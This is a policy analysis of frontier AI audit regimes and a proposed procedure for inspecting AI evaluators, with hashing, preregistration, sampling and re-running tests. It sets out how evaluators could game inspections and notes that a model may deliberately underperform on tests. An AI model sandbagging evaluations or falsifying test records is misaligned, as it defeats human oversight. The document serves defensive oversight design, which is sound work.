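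Illinois was the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law, SB 315, covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. From January 2028, each must hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and checks whether it has met its duties under the law, such as publishing and following a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law does not specifically require the auditor to test a model.

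The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and bars fees that depend on the result. Its competence requirement is looser. The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, so a firm might qualify largely by hiring the right contractor. *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that Didech, an Illinois lawmaker, expects both boutique firms and the large international accounting firms to do this work. Some of the firms whose staff altered audit files or shared exam answers could therefore soon be auditing AI developers.

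The Act's rules on records would make an inspector's job difficult. The developer must keep the full audit report for as long as the model is deployed plus five years, but the Act does not require the auditor to keep its working papers. The developer may also restrict the auditor's note-taking and copying to protect trade secrets and security. An inspector in Illinois might lack the audit file that a PCAOB inspector can read, because the developer never let the auditor keep one.

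The Act has no provision for registering or inspecting the auditors. Its fines apply to developers and can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Federal audits are voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that oversees the rest. The accord creates no legal duties, but the signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in webindia123, *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super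 intelligence*, 2026).

The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. An auditor could also start checking a company's controls before the company has settled the standards for them.

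The accord does not specify who counts as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with audits that differ greatly in rigour. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) adds that without rules, careless auditors can undercut careful ones. Both articles come from people in the auditing business, who may gain from rules that favour established firms, but a developer that can choose any auditor still has a reason to choose a cheap and lenient one.

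The EU supervises its certifiers more closely. Under its AI Act, a private body that wants to certify high-risk AI systems must first show a national authority that it is competent and independent of the developers it assesses. The authority continues to monitor each approved "notified body", and the European Commission can investigate doubts about its competence. Licensing and supervision are not always enough. TÜV Rheinland was a notified body under EU medical device rules when it approved PIP's breast implants.

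The EU scheme also has a narrow scope. Developers of most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act, such as software for screening job applicants, may assess their own systems. Notified bodies do not assess general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The Commission can evaluate those models itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

| | Illinois law | White House accord | EU notified bodies |
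|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor's qualifications | Demonstrated competence; no financial interest in the developer | Must be "independent", with no definition | Competence and independence, checked by a national authority |
| Auditor's records | No duty to keep them; developer may restrict notes and copies | Not specified | Must give documents to the authority on request |
| Oversight of the auditor | None specified | None specified | Authority monitors it and can suspend or withdraw its status |

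### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for a better system. Auditors would use deep access to non-public information to verify developers' safety and security claims, and four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) would indicate how far readers can rely on the result.

| Level | Typical length | Main evidence | What it could still miss | Rough cost |
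|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Queries to the model, some internal documents, the company's word | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Partial access to the model's internals, company records, interviews, repeats of some company tests | Hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Full access to models; authority to examine anything | Compromised monitoring; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
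| AAL-4 | Continuous | Hardware checks, tamper-evident logs, several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The top two levels were not yet feasible when the paper came out in January 2026. METR, an AI evaluator, carried out one of the first audits to reach AAL-1 when it reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk.

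These levels measure how hard it would be for a developer to deceive its evaluator, not how hard it would be for the evaluator to deceive an inspector. They could also give the evaluator a new reason to try. By the paper's very uncertain cost estimates, an evaluator that sold an AAL-2 audit but did only AAL-1 work would save at least $400,000. If an inspector checked one audit in ten and always caught the shortfall, the penalty would have to exceed $4 million to deter this. A boutique firm might not be able to pay that, so the inspector would probably have to rely on the threat of shutting it out of the market.

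### Proposals for checking the evaluators

Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to set up a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. The government would have final approval of its standards, and it could revoke an evaluator's accreditation. They also ask companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for published analysis of audit quality. To make bad work easier to spot, they want evaluators to follow a standard process and make their methods traceable and, where feasible, reproducible. Developers could correct factual errors in a report but not influence its conclusions.

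At AAL-3, an oversight body would also receive unredacted reports and could inspect the audit itself. The paper describes no such inspection at the two lower levels, although it recommends those levels now and evaluators rely most on what the company tells them at those levels. It would make more sense to start inspecting evaluators at AAL-1, when there are few audits and bad habits have had less time to form.

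Some of the paper's contributors work for METR and other organisations that evaluate AI systems. They know the work well, but their employers would benefit from more demand for it.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit evaluators and provide funding. The paper objects that developers currently either test their own systems or choose who does. If the clearinghouse also assigned evaluators to developers, it would resemble the Gujarat experiment, which made pollution auditors far more honest. But a clearinghouse that had chosen and funded an evaluator might be reluctant to say publicly that the evaluator's work was poor, so a separate inspector would still be useful.

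Governments could instead do the testing themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested models before release and found safety problems that developers then fixed. A government tester does not need to keep a client happy. But Brundage and colleagues oppose relying mainly on governments, because most struggle to hire and keep enough experts and to keep up with the industry. They also worry about giving one institution too much power over AI. These concerns are reasonable, but an inspector of AI evaluators would have the same trouble with hiring and pace, since it needs people who can tell a good evaluation from a bad one. It is also unclear who would inspect the government's testers.

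### The routes for gaming

KPMG needed leaks from the PCAOB to learn which of its audits inspectors would review, but an AI evaluator might be able to guess. Suppose three evaluators each take two of the six companies that signed the accord, and an inspector reviews one evaluation by each. A guess would be right half the time, and an evaluator could avoid guessing by preparing the records of both evaluations. A leak would still be useful if it revealed which part of an evaluation the inspector planned to examine, such as the hacking tests or the staff interviews.

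An evaluator that knew of an inspection in advance could tidy the record. It might correct the model version in a settings file, add a reviewer's missing sign-off or run a test that it had skipped. If the model is still available, the late test will produce genuine results under a false date. But, as with a late audit test, the evaluator did not have those results when it reached its conclusion. Fabrication may be easier than in accounting, because a language model can write a plausible transcript of a test that never took place. There may be no outsider who can contradict the transcript, as a bank can contradict a forged bank statement.

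The evaluator could also **leave out unfavourable runs**. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous hacking task in 10 percent of attempts, and the evaluator plans to try 20 times. There is about a 12 percent chance that all 20 attempts will fail. If the evaluator runs five batches of 20, the chance of at least one batch with no successes rises to about 48 percent. If that happens, the evaluator can keep one such batch, delete the other four and truthfully report that the model failed every recorded attempt. Omitting the other batches from the report misleads its readers, and deleting them from the evaluation record also deceives the inspector.

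An evaluator can have a legitimate reason to omit some runs, because test software crashes. Suppose 30 of 100 runs crash and the model succeeds in 14 of the other 70. Its success rate is 14 percent if crashes count as failures and 20 percent if the evaluator excludes them. If the developer has promised extra safeguards at 15 percent, an evaluator that chooses how to count crashes after seeing the results can decide whether the developer has to add them.

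An evaluator makes many such judgements, and it could **write the reasons afterwards**. For example, it might test only three of ten risk areas because the developer gave it two weeks. When the inspector asks about the other seven, it could write a memo claiming they were low priorities. The contract spreadsheet in the Carillion inspection served much the same purpose.

An evaluator doesn't need to falsify documents to **test less thoroughly** where nobody will look. To find out what a model can do, a tester may have to try many prompts, give the model better tools or let it work on a task for days. An evaluator that stops early can keep a complete and accurate record of a weak test. Brundage and colleagues note that the success of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, depends on the testers' skill. If the inspector mostly repeats automated tests because they are easy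 to repeat, the evaluator can save money on skilled testers and interviews.

Finally, evaluators could **share answers on staff exams**. The paper proposes accrediting evaluators through tiered certifications and specialty endorsements. If these involve online multiple-choice tests, staff could cheat on them as easily as auditors did. An evaluator could also list a respected expert on its team who does almost none of the work. The Illinois law requires the report to name the people involved in the audit, but not to state what each of them did.

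| Route | Precedent in accounting | Evidence among AI evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Learning what the inspector will examine | KPMG's leaked lists | None; inferred |
| Tidying the record | Altered and backdated audit files | None; inferred |
| Leaving out runs | No close match | Public reports often omit methods, so outsiders can't tell; hiding runs from an inspector is inferred |
| Writing reasons afterwards | The Carillion spreadsheet | None; inferred |
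| Testing less where nobody looks | Extra effort on audits likely to face internal inspection | Limited testing is common, but limited access is a known cause; doing it to exploit an inspector is inferred |
| Cheating on staff exams | Cases at all of the Big Four | None; inferred |

The evidence in the third and fifth rows comes from Brundage and colleagues' review of practice up to December 2025. Most evaluators had no more access than ordinary users. Evaluations were typically one-off and done under confidential contracts. When evaluators used non-public information, developers could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the evaluation. These conditions make gaming easier, but they are not evidence that any evaluator set out to deceive.

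### When the developer deceives the evaluator

A developer can game an evaluation without the evaluator doing anything wrong. The developer might provide a safer version of the model than the one it releases, or show the evaluator its best-behaved product and not mention a riskier one that it uses internally. It might watch the tests and train the next model to pass them. The model itself may perform worse than it could, which Brundage and colleagues expect to become more likely as systems become more capable.

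In all these cases, the evaluation record may be complete and accurate. An inspector repeating the tests on the version the evaluator received would get the same misleading result. The inspector should therefore ask whether the evaluator made the checks that its claimed level of assurance requires. At AAL-2, for instance, evaluators are supposed to verify that the model they test is the one the company has deployed. An evaluator that skipped this check did poor work, and if it later wrote a false record of the check, it also deceived the inspector.

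It can be hard to tell who is responsible for a gap in the record. If the inspector asks for missing transcripts, the evaluator can say the developer would not let it keep copies. This could easily be true under the Illinois law, which makes it a convenient excuse. The developer may have little reason to contradict an evaluator that gave it a good report.

### How AI evaluation differs from financial auditing

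An AI evaluator may have only a few clients, so losing one could cost it much of its income. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron as a warning of what can happen when auditors get most of their revenue from a few large clients. Evaluators are also harder to punish when there are few of them, because barring one might leave some developers without a qualified auditor. With so few evaluators, though, an inspector could review a large share of their evaluations. If each evaluation had a 50 percent chance of inspection, and an inspection was sure to find a shortcut, a penalty of just over twice the money saved would deter it.

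Inspectors can repeat many AI tests more easily than audit tests, but they would have to be quick. Developers update their systems constantly, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an AI audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. An inspector who works at the PCAOB's pace may find that the developer has withdrawn the model. Even if the developer has kept a copy, the inspector may need special access, for example to a version without safeguards. The developer would then have some control over whether anyone could check the evaluator it had hired.

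Results also vary by chance. If a model succeeds in 25 percent of attempts, two honest testers who each make 100 attempts will differ by at least ten successes about one time in eight. So if the evaluator reported 20 successes and the inspector found 30, that would be weak evidence of misconduct. With 1,000 attempts each, a gap between 20 and 30 percent would almost never arise by chance, but long tests with expensive models may cost too much to repeat that often. Interviews and judgements about a company's safety culture, which may make up much of an Illinois audit, are even harder to repeat.

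The lack of settled standards makes poor work hard to define. A PCAOB inspector can cite a standard when recording a Part I.A deficiency. The Illinois law tells AI auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but Brundage and colleagues describe the standards for evaluating AI as nascent. If one evaluator gives a model 20 attempts at a task and another gives it 500, the inspector may have no rule that makes 20 too few. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, so a detailed rule might soon be out of date. Under the accord, the audited companies will meet regularly to agree on standards, which gives them a chance to keep the standards lax.

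People with the right expertise are scarce and may move between developers, evaluators and government. A former evaluator can make a good inspector because they know where testers cut corners. They may also have friends at their old firm and hope for a job there, as Jeffrey Wada hoped for one at KPMG. Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between industry and audit roles. The Illinois law requires the audit report to disclose individual auditors' conflicts of interest but sets no waiting period.

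A small field may also discourage informants. A tester who reports their employer for deleting runs might worry that the few other organisations that could employ them will hear about it. The Illinois law's whistleblower section protects certain employees from retaliation by frontier developers, but doesn't prohibit retaliation by the firms that audit those developers. Developers must tell covered employees about their rights, but audit firms' staff would have to find out for themselves whether other state law protects them.

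## An inspection procedure for AI evaluators

Nobody has tried a complete procedure for inspecting AI evaluators. The nine steps below combine lessons from the audit cases with methods that election officials and computer scientists use for similar problems. The evidence for them is uneven. For example, Colorado already audits its elections in roughly the order of steps 2 and 3, while the case for step 4 is fairly weak.

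| Step | Gaming it makes harder | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Register the evaluation before testing | Reporting only the best runs; choosing the scoring afterwards | Planning time and some flexibility | Secret trial runs |
| 2. Lodge a hash of the full record on the day of the report | Editing, deleting or backdating records later | Storing the record | Anything false from the start |
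| 3. Only then draw the sample, partly at random and partly by risk | Predicting or leaking the selection | Inspectors have to keep time free | A few falsehoods in a large record |
| 4. Give only hours of notice | Coaching; new papers passed off as old | Disruption | Stories that staff agreed on earlier |
| 5. Compare the record with the developer's usage logs | Omitting runs | The developer has to keep and share logs | Runs on other accounts; collusion with the developer |
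| 6. Re-run a sample of the tests | Inventing or altering results | Computing fees and access to the model | Weak tests |
| 7. Test staff on supervised practical tasks | Sharing exam answers; listing experts who do no work | Examiners' time | Skilled people who cut corners |
| 8. Restrict and log access to the selection, with cooling-off periods | Leaks by inspectors | Harder recruitment | What people remember and pass on in person |
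| 9. Protect informants and penalise false records | Schemes that several people know about | Investigations, including of mistaken tips | One person acting alone |

### Registering the evaluation

Before testing, the evaluator files a short plan with the inspector, and the inspector dates it. The plan names the model version, the tests, the number of attempts at each task and the rules for scoring and for counting crashes. An evaluator that has registered 20 attempts can't run five batches of 20 and report the most reassuring one unless it hides the other four.

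Selective reporting can change a model's published score substantially. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Chatbot Arena, which ranks AI models by users' votes, let a few developers test several models privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. An evaluator that wanted a model to look harmless could use the same method to report only the lowest score.

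Some researchers have already registered AI tests strictly. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) fixed its datasets, 11 test configurations and rules for excluding answers on 25 March 2026. The researchers then tested six models that came out later, so they could not have tried the tests on those models first.

An AI evaluator usually tests a model that already exists, so it could run the tests in secret and then register whichever version of them gave the result it wanted. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) asks researchers to disclose their trial runs, including how many prompts they tried. It also rejects the criticism that there is little point in registering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, arguing that cheap experiments need registration more because cost doesn't stop people from repeating them until they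 like the result.

Registration suits exploratory work less well, because someone looking for new ways to make a model misbehave can't list them in advance. The plan can instead state the aim and the hours set aside, and the evaluator can add dated amendments as it learns more. If an amendment comes straight after an unwelcome result, the inspector should ask about it.

### Lodging a hash

A hash is a digital fingerprint of a file, like the one that would have exposed Humayoun Khan's swapped memo at PwC.

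In a toy version, the record is the number of successes in each of four batches of tests: 3, 0, 5 and 2. The evaluator starts with the 3. For each later number, it multiplies the running total by 31, adds the number and keeps only the last three digits. The total goes from 3 to 93, then to 888 (from 2,888) and finally to 530 (from 27,530), which is the hash. If the evaluator later changes the 5 to a 1, the hash becomes 406. An inspector that received the hash 530 on the day of the report will know that the record has changed.

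The toy example has only 1,000 possible codes, so a cheat could find a different record that also gives 530. A real hash function such as SHA-256 has about 10⁷⁷ possible codes, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same code. The code also reveals nothing useful about the record if the evaluator first adds a long random number to the file, which stops anyone from identifying the contents by testing likely guesses.

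The evaluator should hash each item separately as well as the whole record. An item is one attempt at one task, with its prompts, the model's responses, the settings and the score. If the evaluator lodges 200 item hashes, it can later hand over 20 items, and the inspector can confirm that those 20 are unchanged without seeing the other 180.

A hash can prove that a record hasn't changed since it was hashed, but not that the record was true. If a tester invents a transcript on Monday and the evaluator lodges its hash on Tuesday, the invented transcript will pass the check. A hash also can't show what the evaluator left out. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a system for keeping tamper-evident logs of AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. The system's stated guarantee covers the integrity of the events it records, but not whether every event reaches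 it.

Records can also be false by accident. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, examined the published records of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public ranking of AI agents. One of its tests asks an agent to change flight bookings for a simulated customer. In 68 percent of the 2,334 records from that test, the list of the agent's actions included actions by the grading software. In 58 of them, the agent had used no tools, yet the record contained the complete correct sequence of actions. Hashing would have preserved these errors, so an evaluation record needs to mark whether the model, the tester or the software produced each line.

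The hash has to be out of the evaluator's control, because someone who controls the storage could change a record and recalculate all the hashes, as *AuditWeave* (2026) acknowledges about its own record-keeping software. Some evaluation tools don't use hashes yet. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026) describes a common format for testing agents, but hashing is only planned and the reports are still unsigned, so anyone who handles a report could edit it.

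Many records also lack information that an inspector would need. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a shared format for evaluation results and used it to collect results on 22,235 models. The format has fields for every prompt and response, but they are optional. On average across the 31 source formats, only 23 percent of entries gave the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. An inspector would have to make such fields compulsory.

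Calculating a hash takes almost no effort. Audit firms now get 14 days to complete their files, but an evaluator whose software records each test as it happens should be able to submit the hash on the day it reports.

### Drawing the sample afterwards

Once the inspector has the hash, it can choose what to check. Colorado audits its elections in this order. Under the Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2024), counties whose voting systems can export a record of each ballot must upload a file of those records and its hash on the tenth day after the election. On the thirteenth day, members of the public take turns rolling ten-sided dice to produce a number at least 20 digits long. A program uses the number to pick the ballots that people will compare with the uploaded records. The Colorado Department of State's *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated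 Election* (2025) describes a meeting where participants rolled 20 dice for this purpose.

A county can't quietly correct the records of the chosen ballots, because it uploaded the records before anyone knew which ballots the program would pick. State employees can't leak the selection either, because it doesn't exist until the dice are rolled. These audits show that the method is practical on a large scale, but not how often it catches anyone.

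AI evaluators have few clients, so picking one evaluation out of two or three would be too easy to predict. The inspector should instead look at every evaluation, if it can, and draw items within each one. Suppose an evaluation has 200 items, of which the evaluator has falsified 15, and the inspector checks 20 at random. The chance of picking at least one falsified item is

1 − C(185, 20) / C(200, 20) ≈ 0.81,

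where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Checking 35 items would raise the chance to 95 percent. These figures assume that inspectors recognise a falsified item when they see one. If they recognise only half of them, the chance with 20 items falls to about 54 percent.

Random checks are much worse at finding falsehoods when there are only a few. If three of the 200 items are false, a random sample of 20 has a 27 percent chance of including at least one of them. Three false items may not change an average score much, but a single hidden success at a dangerous task could change the evaluation's conclusion. The inspector should therefore choose some items by risk, such as tests of the most dangerous abilities, runs that the evaluator excluded as crashes, and cases where a person overruled the automatic score.

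Colorado's audit continues until the evidence for the result is strong enough or people have counted every ballot by hand. Similarly, an inspector that finds one falsified item in an AI evaluator's record should check many more, because it can no longer trust the rest.

Short notice matters less once the evaluator has lodged the hash, because it can't then change the record without being detected. It could still rehearse answers with its testers or, like the KPMG team in the Carillion inspection, write a new document and claim it was left out by mistake. A few hours' notice gives the evaluator time to find the right people, but not to do much of either. The inspector can announce the week of its visit months ahead, as with audit firms. The Danish hospital trial found no benefit from surprise visits, so if money is tight, short notice is probably the first requirement to relax.

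### Finding omitted runs

In Colorado, each county also keeps a list of its ballots independently of the voting system, and checks that the number of ballots matches the number of electronic records. Without this check, a county could upload a file with a valid hash but a thousand votes missing.

For an AI evaluation, the developer's usage log can serve as the independent count. A developer that gives an evaluator access to a model through its servers can log the account, the time and the amount of text in each request. The inspector doesn't need to see what the requests contained. If the evaluator's record covers 2,000 requests but the log shows 10,000 from the evaluator's account, the evaluator might have run five batches and kept one.

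There are also innocent explanations. The evaluator may have made trial runs, which it should have disclosed when it registered, or software may have retried failed requests automatically. Some items may never have run properly. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in a well-known programming test because of technical difficulties. Counting errors are also common. Liu found that HAL had counted usage exactly twice in 70 of 134 runs and correctly in 46, so a log showing twice the expected usage would not prove that there were hidden runs.

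An evaluator could avoid the check by using another account, or by running the tests on its own computers if it has a copy of the model. The developer may also want unfavourable runs left out, and supply a log without them. Making the developer lodge a hash of its log on the day of the report would stop it from tailoring the log later, but the evaluator and developer could still agree on a false log beforehand.

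### Running the tests again

The cheapest way to check a result is to rescore the recorded responses without running the model again. Liu examined nine models that HAL had run on its airline test with two kinds of agent software, one built for the test and one for general use. The general-use software had scored 13 points lower. But the grader ran only if a conversation ended in a particular way, so it had graded 51 percent of the general-use software's attempts and recorded the rest as failures. When Liu graded the ungraded attempts under the same rules, the gap disappeared.

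If the scoring holds up, the inspector can re-run some of the tasks. Suppose the evaluator reported that a model solved 62 of 100 tasks, and on the inspector's re-run it solves 45. The average of the two rates is 0.535, so the usual test for a difference gives

z = (0.62 − 0.45) / √(0.535 × 0.465 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 2.4.

The gap is therefore about 2.4 times its typical random variation. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 1.6 percent of the time. That is too often to justify accusing anyone, because an inspector that re-ran 50 honest evaluations would have a 55 percent chance of finding at least one such gap.

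Comparing the results task by task is more informative. Suppose the model solved 38 tasks in both runs, 24 only in the evaluator's run and seven only in the inspector's. If the runs differed only by chance, the 31 tasks with different results should split about evenly. A split of 24 to seven gives a z of about 3.1, which is stronger evidence of a real difference than the totals alone. The inspector can also start by reading the 24 tasks that the model solved only in the evaluator's run.

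Some tests vary more than this calculation assumes. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) ran the same 95-task test in full 23 times, and the scores ranged from 57.9 to 76.8 percent. That 18.9-point range is wider than the 17-point gap in the example, although two random runs would usually differ by much less. The test was unusually noisy because an AI judge wrote new marking criteria each time.

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) found less variation in a programming test with 500 tasks. They ran each set-up ten times, and its best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory makes a model give the same answer every time, did not remove the variation. The inspector should therefore run its sample several times and ask the evaluator to do the same.

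Re-running automated tests can be cheap. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) reported 21,730 attempts at a total cost of about $40,000, or less than $2 each. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the typical cost of running one agent on eight sets of tests at roughly $800. Tests in which a model works for days, or human experts try to misuse it, will cost far more, so the inspector could afford to repeat only a few.

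Repeat measurements were also part of the package of reforms that made pollution auditors in Gujarat more honest, so re-running evaluations may deter false results as well as detect them.

### Innocent causes to exclude first

Before treating a gap as suspicious, the inspector has to check that it ran the same test on the same model under the same conditions as the evaluator. Several ordinary differences can produce a gap of 17 points or more.

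The testing software is one thing that can affect a model's score. Batzner and colleagues cite the model LLaMA 65B, which scored 63.7 on a general knowledge test with one program and 48.8 with another. When they repeated some published tests, one program selected different questions because an update had changed the order of the rows in the data.

The test itself may have changed. A new version of Terminal-Bench (2026), a set of tasks that agents carry out on a computer's command line, altered 28 tasks, and several that no agent had previously solved became solvable. Re-scoring old responses can also go wrong after an update. On a different test, Liu found that new scoring software had misread four old files, which lowered their scores by 59 to 82 points, and had printed the results without reporting an error.

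Scores also depend on the computer that runs the test. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, the same model scored six percentage points higher on Terminal-Bench with unlimited computing resources than with strict limits. Anthropic's staff had also noticed scores varying with the time of day, probably because the servers were busier at some hours, but had not measured this.

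Internet access can make an even bigger difference, because an agent may find the answers online. When Cursor, which makes a coding tool, restricted access to the internet and to earlier versions of the code, one leading model's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent, and the score of Cursor's own model fell from 74.7 to 54.0 percent. An inspector that re-ran an honest evaluation on a more secure computer could easily mistake a drop like this for fraud.

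Finally, the model may not be quite the same, because developers update their models and the companies that run them make mistakes. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions a fault in Anthropic's service that degraded the model's answers for weeks before the company noticed.

The inspector can rule out most of these causes if the record includes the exact versions, settings and computer specifications, and if the developer keeps a copy of the model. If the gap remains, the inspector should read the items where the results differ and question the testers. If the record lacks those technical details, the inspector can't say why the results differ and should record a documentation failure instead of implying fraud.

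### Proving which model produced a transcript

Re-running an evaluation can cast doubt on a score, but not on a particular transcript, because the new text will differ even if the original transcript is genuine. Researchers have recently developed more direct checks.

A model picks its words partly at random, using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. In the method of Karvonen and colleagues, a verifier who knows the seed compares each token (a word or part of a word) with the one the model should have picked. More than 98 percent of tokens matched in honest cases, and the method detected a cheaper, compressed version of a model within 300 tokens. The researchers did not test it on forged evaluation records, but a transcript from a different model should match much less well.

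The verifier can feed the finished transcript into the model all at once, which is faster than generating it again. But the check requires the model itself, so the developer or someone the developer trusts would have to do it.

*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a check on companies that run models for customers. The company first commits to a particular model, an auditor sends ordinary-looking requests at random, and the company has to prove that it answered those requests properly. If the company cheats on a tenth of all requests and the check detects only 1 percent of the bad answers, the auditor needs about 3,000 requests for a 95 percent chance of catching it. The check slowed the company's service by less than 1 percent.

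This method would be less useful against a developer that gives its evaluator a specially well-behaved model. It assumes that the company can't tell the auditor's requests from anyone else's, but a developer usually knows which account belongs to the evaluator.

Trusted hardware, a chip with a sealed area that even the machine's owner can't read or alter, offers stronger evidence. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) used such a chip to build a prototype. The developer loads an encrypted model and the evaluator loads encrypted tests, so neither sees the other's secrets. The chip runs the tests and signs a statement that links the hashes of the model, the test code and the data to the result.

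The prototype worked on a small model with 500 prompts from each of three tests, but it was slow and expensive. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $0.12 on an ordinary graphics chip, the kind that usually runs AI models. Much of the extra cost came from using general-purpose processors.

Newer graphics chips have sealed areas of their own. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that using these areas reduced a model's output by about 1 to 3 percent with well-configured software and by 30 to 40 percent with standard software. They work for the company Confidential.ai and assumed the chips were secure. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) measured an older chip and also found a clear slowdown.

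These results suggest that cost doesn't have to stop evaluators from using trusted hardware for automated tests, at least for models that fit on one machine. But everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and a signed result doesn't show that the test was any good or that the evaluator ran it only once. The chip would have to send every result to a log that the evaluator can't edit, and the inspector could then compare that log with the registered plan.

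### Testers, inspectors and informants

An inspector can test an evaluator's staff by asking them to find faults planted in an evaluation record, much as auditors could be tested with an audit file. The HAL airline records would make a good exercise, to see whether staff notice that the grader skipped about half of the general agent's attempts. Staff should take the test in a supervised room, on the inspector's computers, with any AI tools they normally use. The inspector will need new cases regularly, or staff will pass the answers around. A named expert who has done none of the work will probably struggle if asked to explain how the team reached its conclusions.

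The inspector also has to guard against leaks by its own staff. The dice protect the random part of the selection, but people choose the risk-based part, and someone could leak it. Only the team inspecting an evaluator should be able to open its list, and inspectors who start job-hunting should lose access. Both controls would have hindered the PCAOB's leakers. Someone outside the team should review the access log.

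The cooling-off periods that Brundage and colleagues want for auditors could also apply to inspectors. Paying former inspectors during these periods would make it easier to recruit inspectors, but it would be expensive.

The law should protect staff at the evaluator and the developer who report false records directly to the inspector, and it should treat juniors leniently if they took part on a manager's orders and came forward promptly. A small evaluator may be unable to pay a fine large enough to deter false records, so the inspector also needs the power to bar the evaluator and the people responsible.

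Honest mistakes need different treatment. The team that runs HAL reproduced the three errors Liu reported to it and published warnings within five weeks. An evaluator that responds this way should face little or no penalty, or others will learn to keep quiet about their errors. The evaluator should add the correction to the record as a new, dated entry with its own hash and leave the original entry in place.

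### Objections

The procedure may cost too much for small evaluators. Suppose staff need two hours to explain each sampled item, so 20 items take one person a week and cost $5,000. That is less than 2 percent of the price of a $300,000 audit but a quarter of the price of a $20,000 study. The inspector could check fewer items in small studies and provide free software for registering plans and making hashes. Developers could pay for the inspections through a levy, which would also keep the inspector from depending on the evaluators it inspects for money.

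An inspector can check a lot with little money if the records are good. Liu found errors in two well-maintained leaderboards in a few days, using only published files and without running any models.

Developers will worry that an inspection could expose their secrets. The hash reveals nothing about the record, and the inspector needs to see only the sampled items. It could read them on the developer's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, as Brundage and colleagues suggest for evaluators. A harder problem arises if the developer refuses to let the evaluator keep any records, as the Illinois law allows. In that case, the developer should store the full record, and the evaluator should send the hash directly to the inspector. The developer could still lose or destroy the record but could not replace it unnoticed. If a sampled item is missing, the inspector should treat the result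 as unverified.

Some records are dangerous because a test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon may produce instructions that work. If an inspector collected such records from every evaluator, its archive would be an obvious target for thieves, so the inspector should hold only the hashes and leave the records encrypted where they are. Inspectors with the right clearance could read the most hazardous items on a computer with no internet connection. The law could also set a date for deleting those items. Nobody could check them after that, but keeping instructions for a weapon indefinitely so that someone can audit them seems worse.

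The hardest objection to answer is that evaluators will start working to satisfy the inspector. Auditors have described producing more documents for PCAOB inspectors and thinking less, and AI evaluators might do the same. They might also favour short, reproducible automated tests over long, creative attempts to find out what a model can do. Every item would then pass inspection, but the evaluation would be worse than before.

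Inspectors can reduce this risk by relying on automatic logs instead of asking for explanatory memos, and by not publishing a single pass rate for evaluators to advertise. They should also sometimes look for what the evaluator missed. For one evaluation in ten, for example, the inspector could give its own skilled tester three days to find a dangerous ability the evaluator had not reported. One success would not prove that the evaluator had been careless, because the tester might have been lucky or had better tools. But if the inspector's testers kept finding such abilities in models the same evaluator had passed, that evaluator's tests would probably be too weak, however good its records were.
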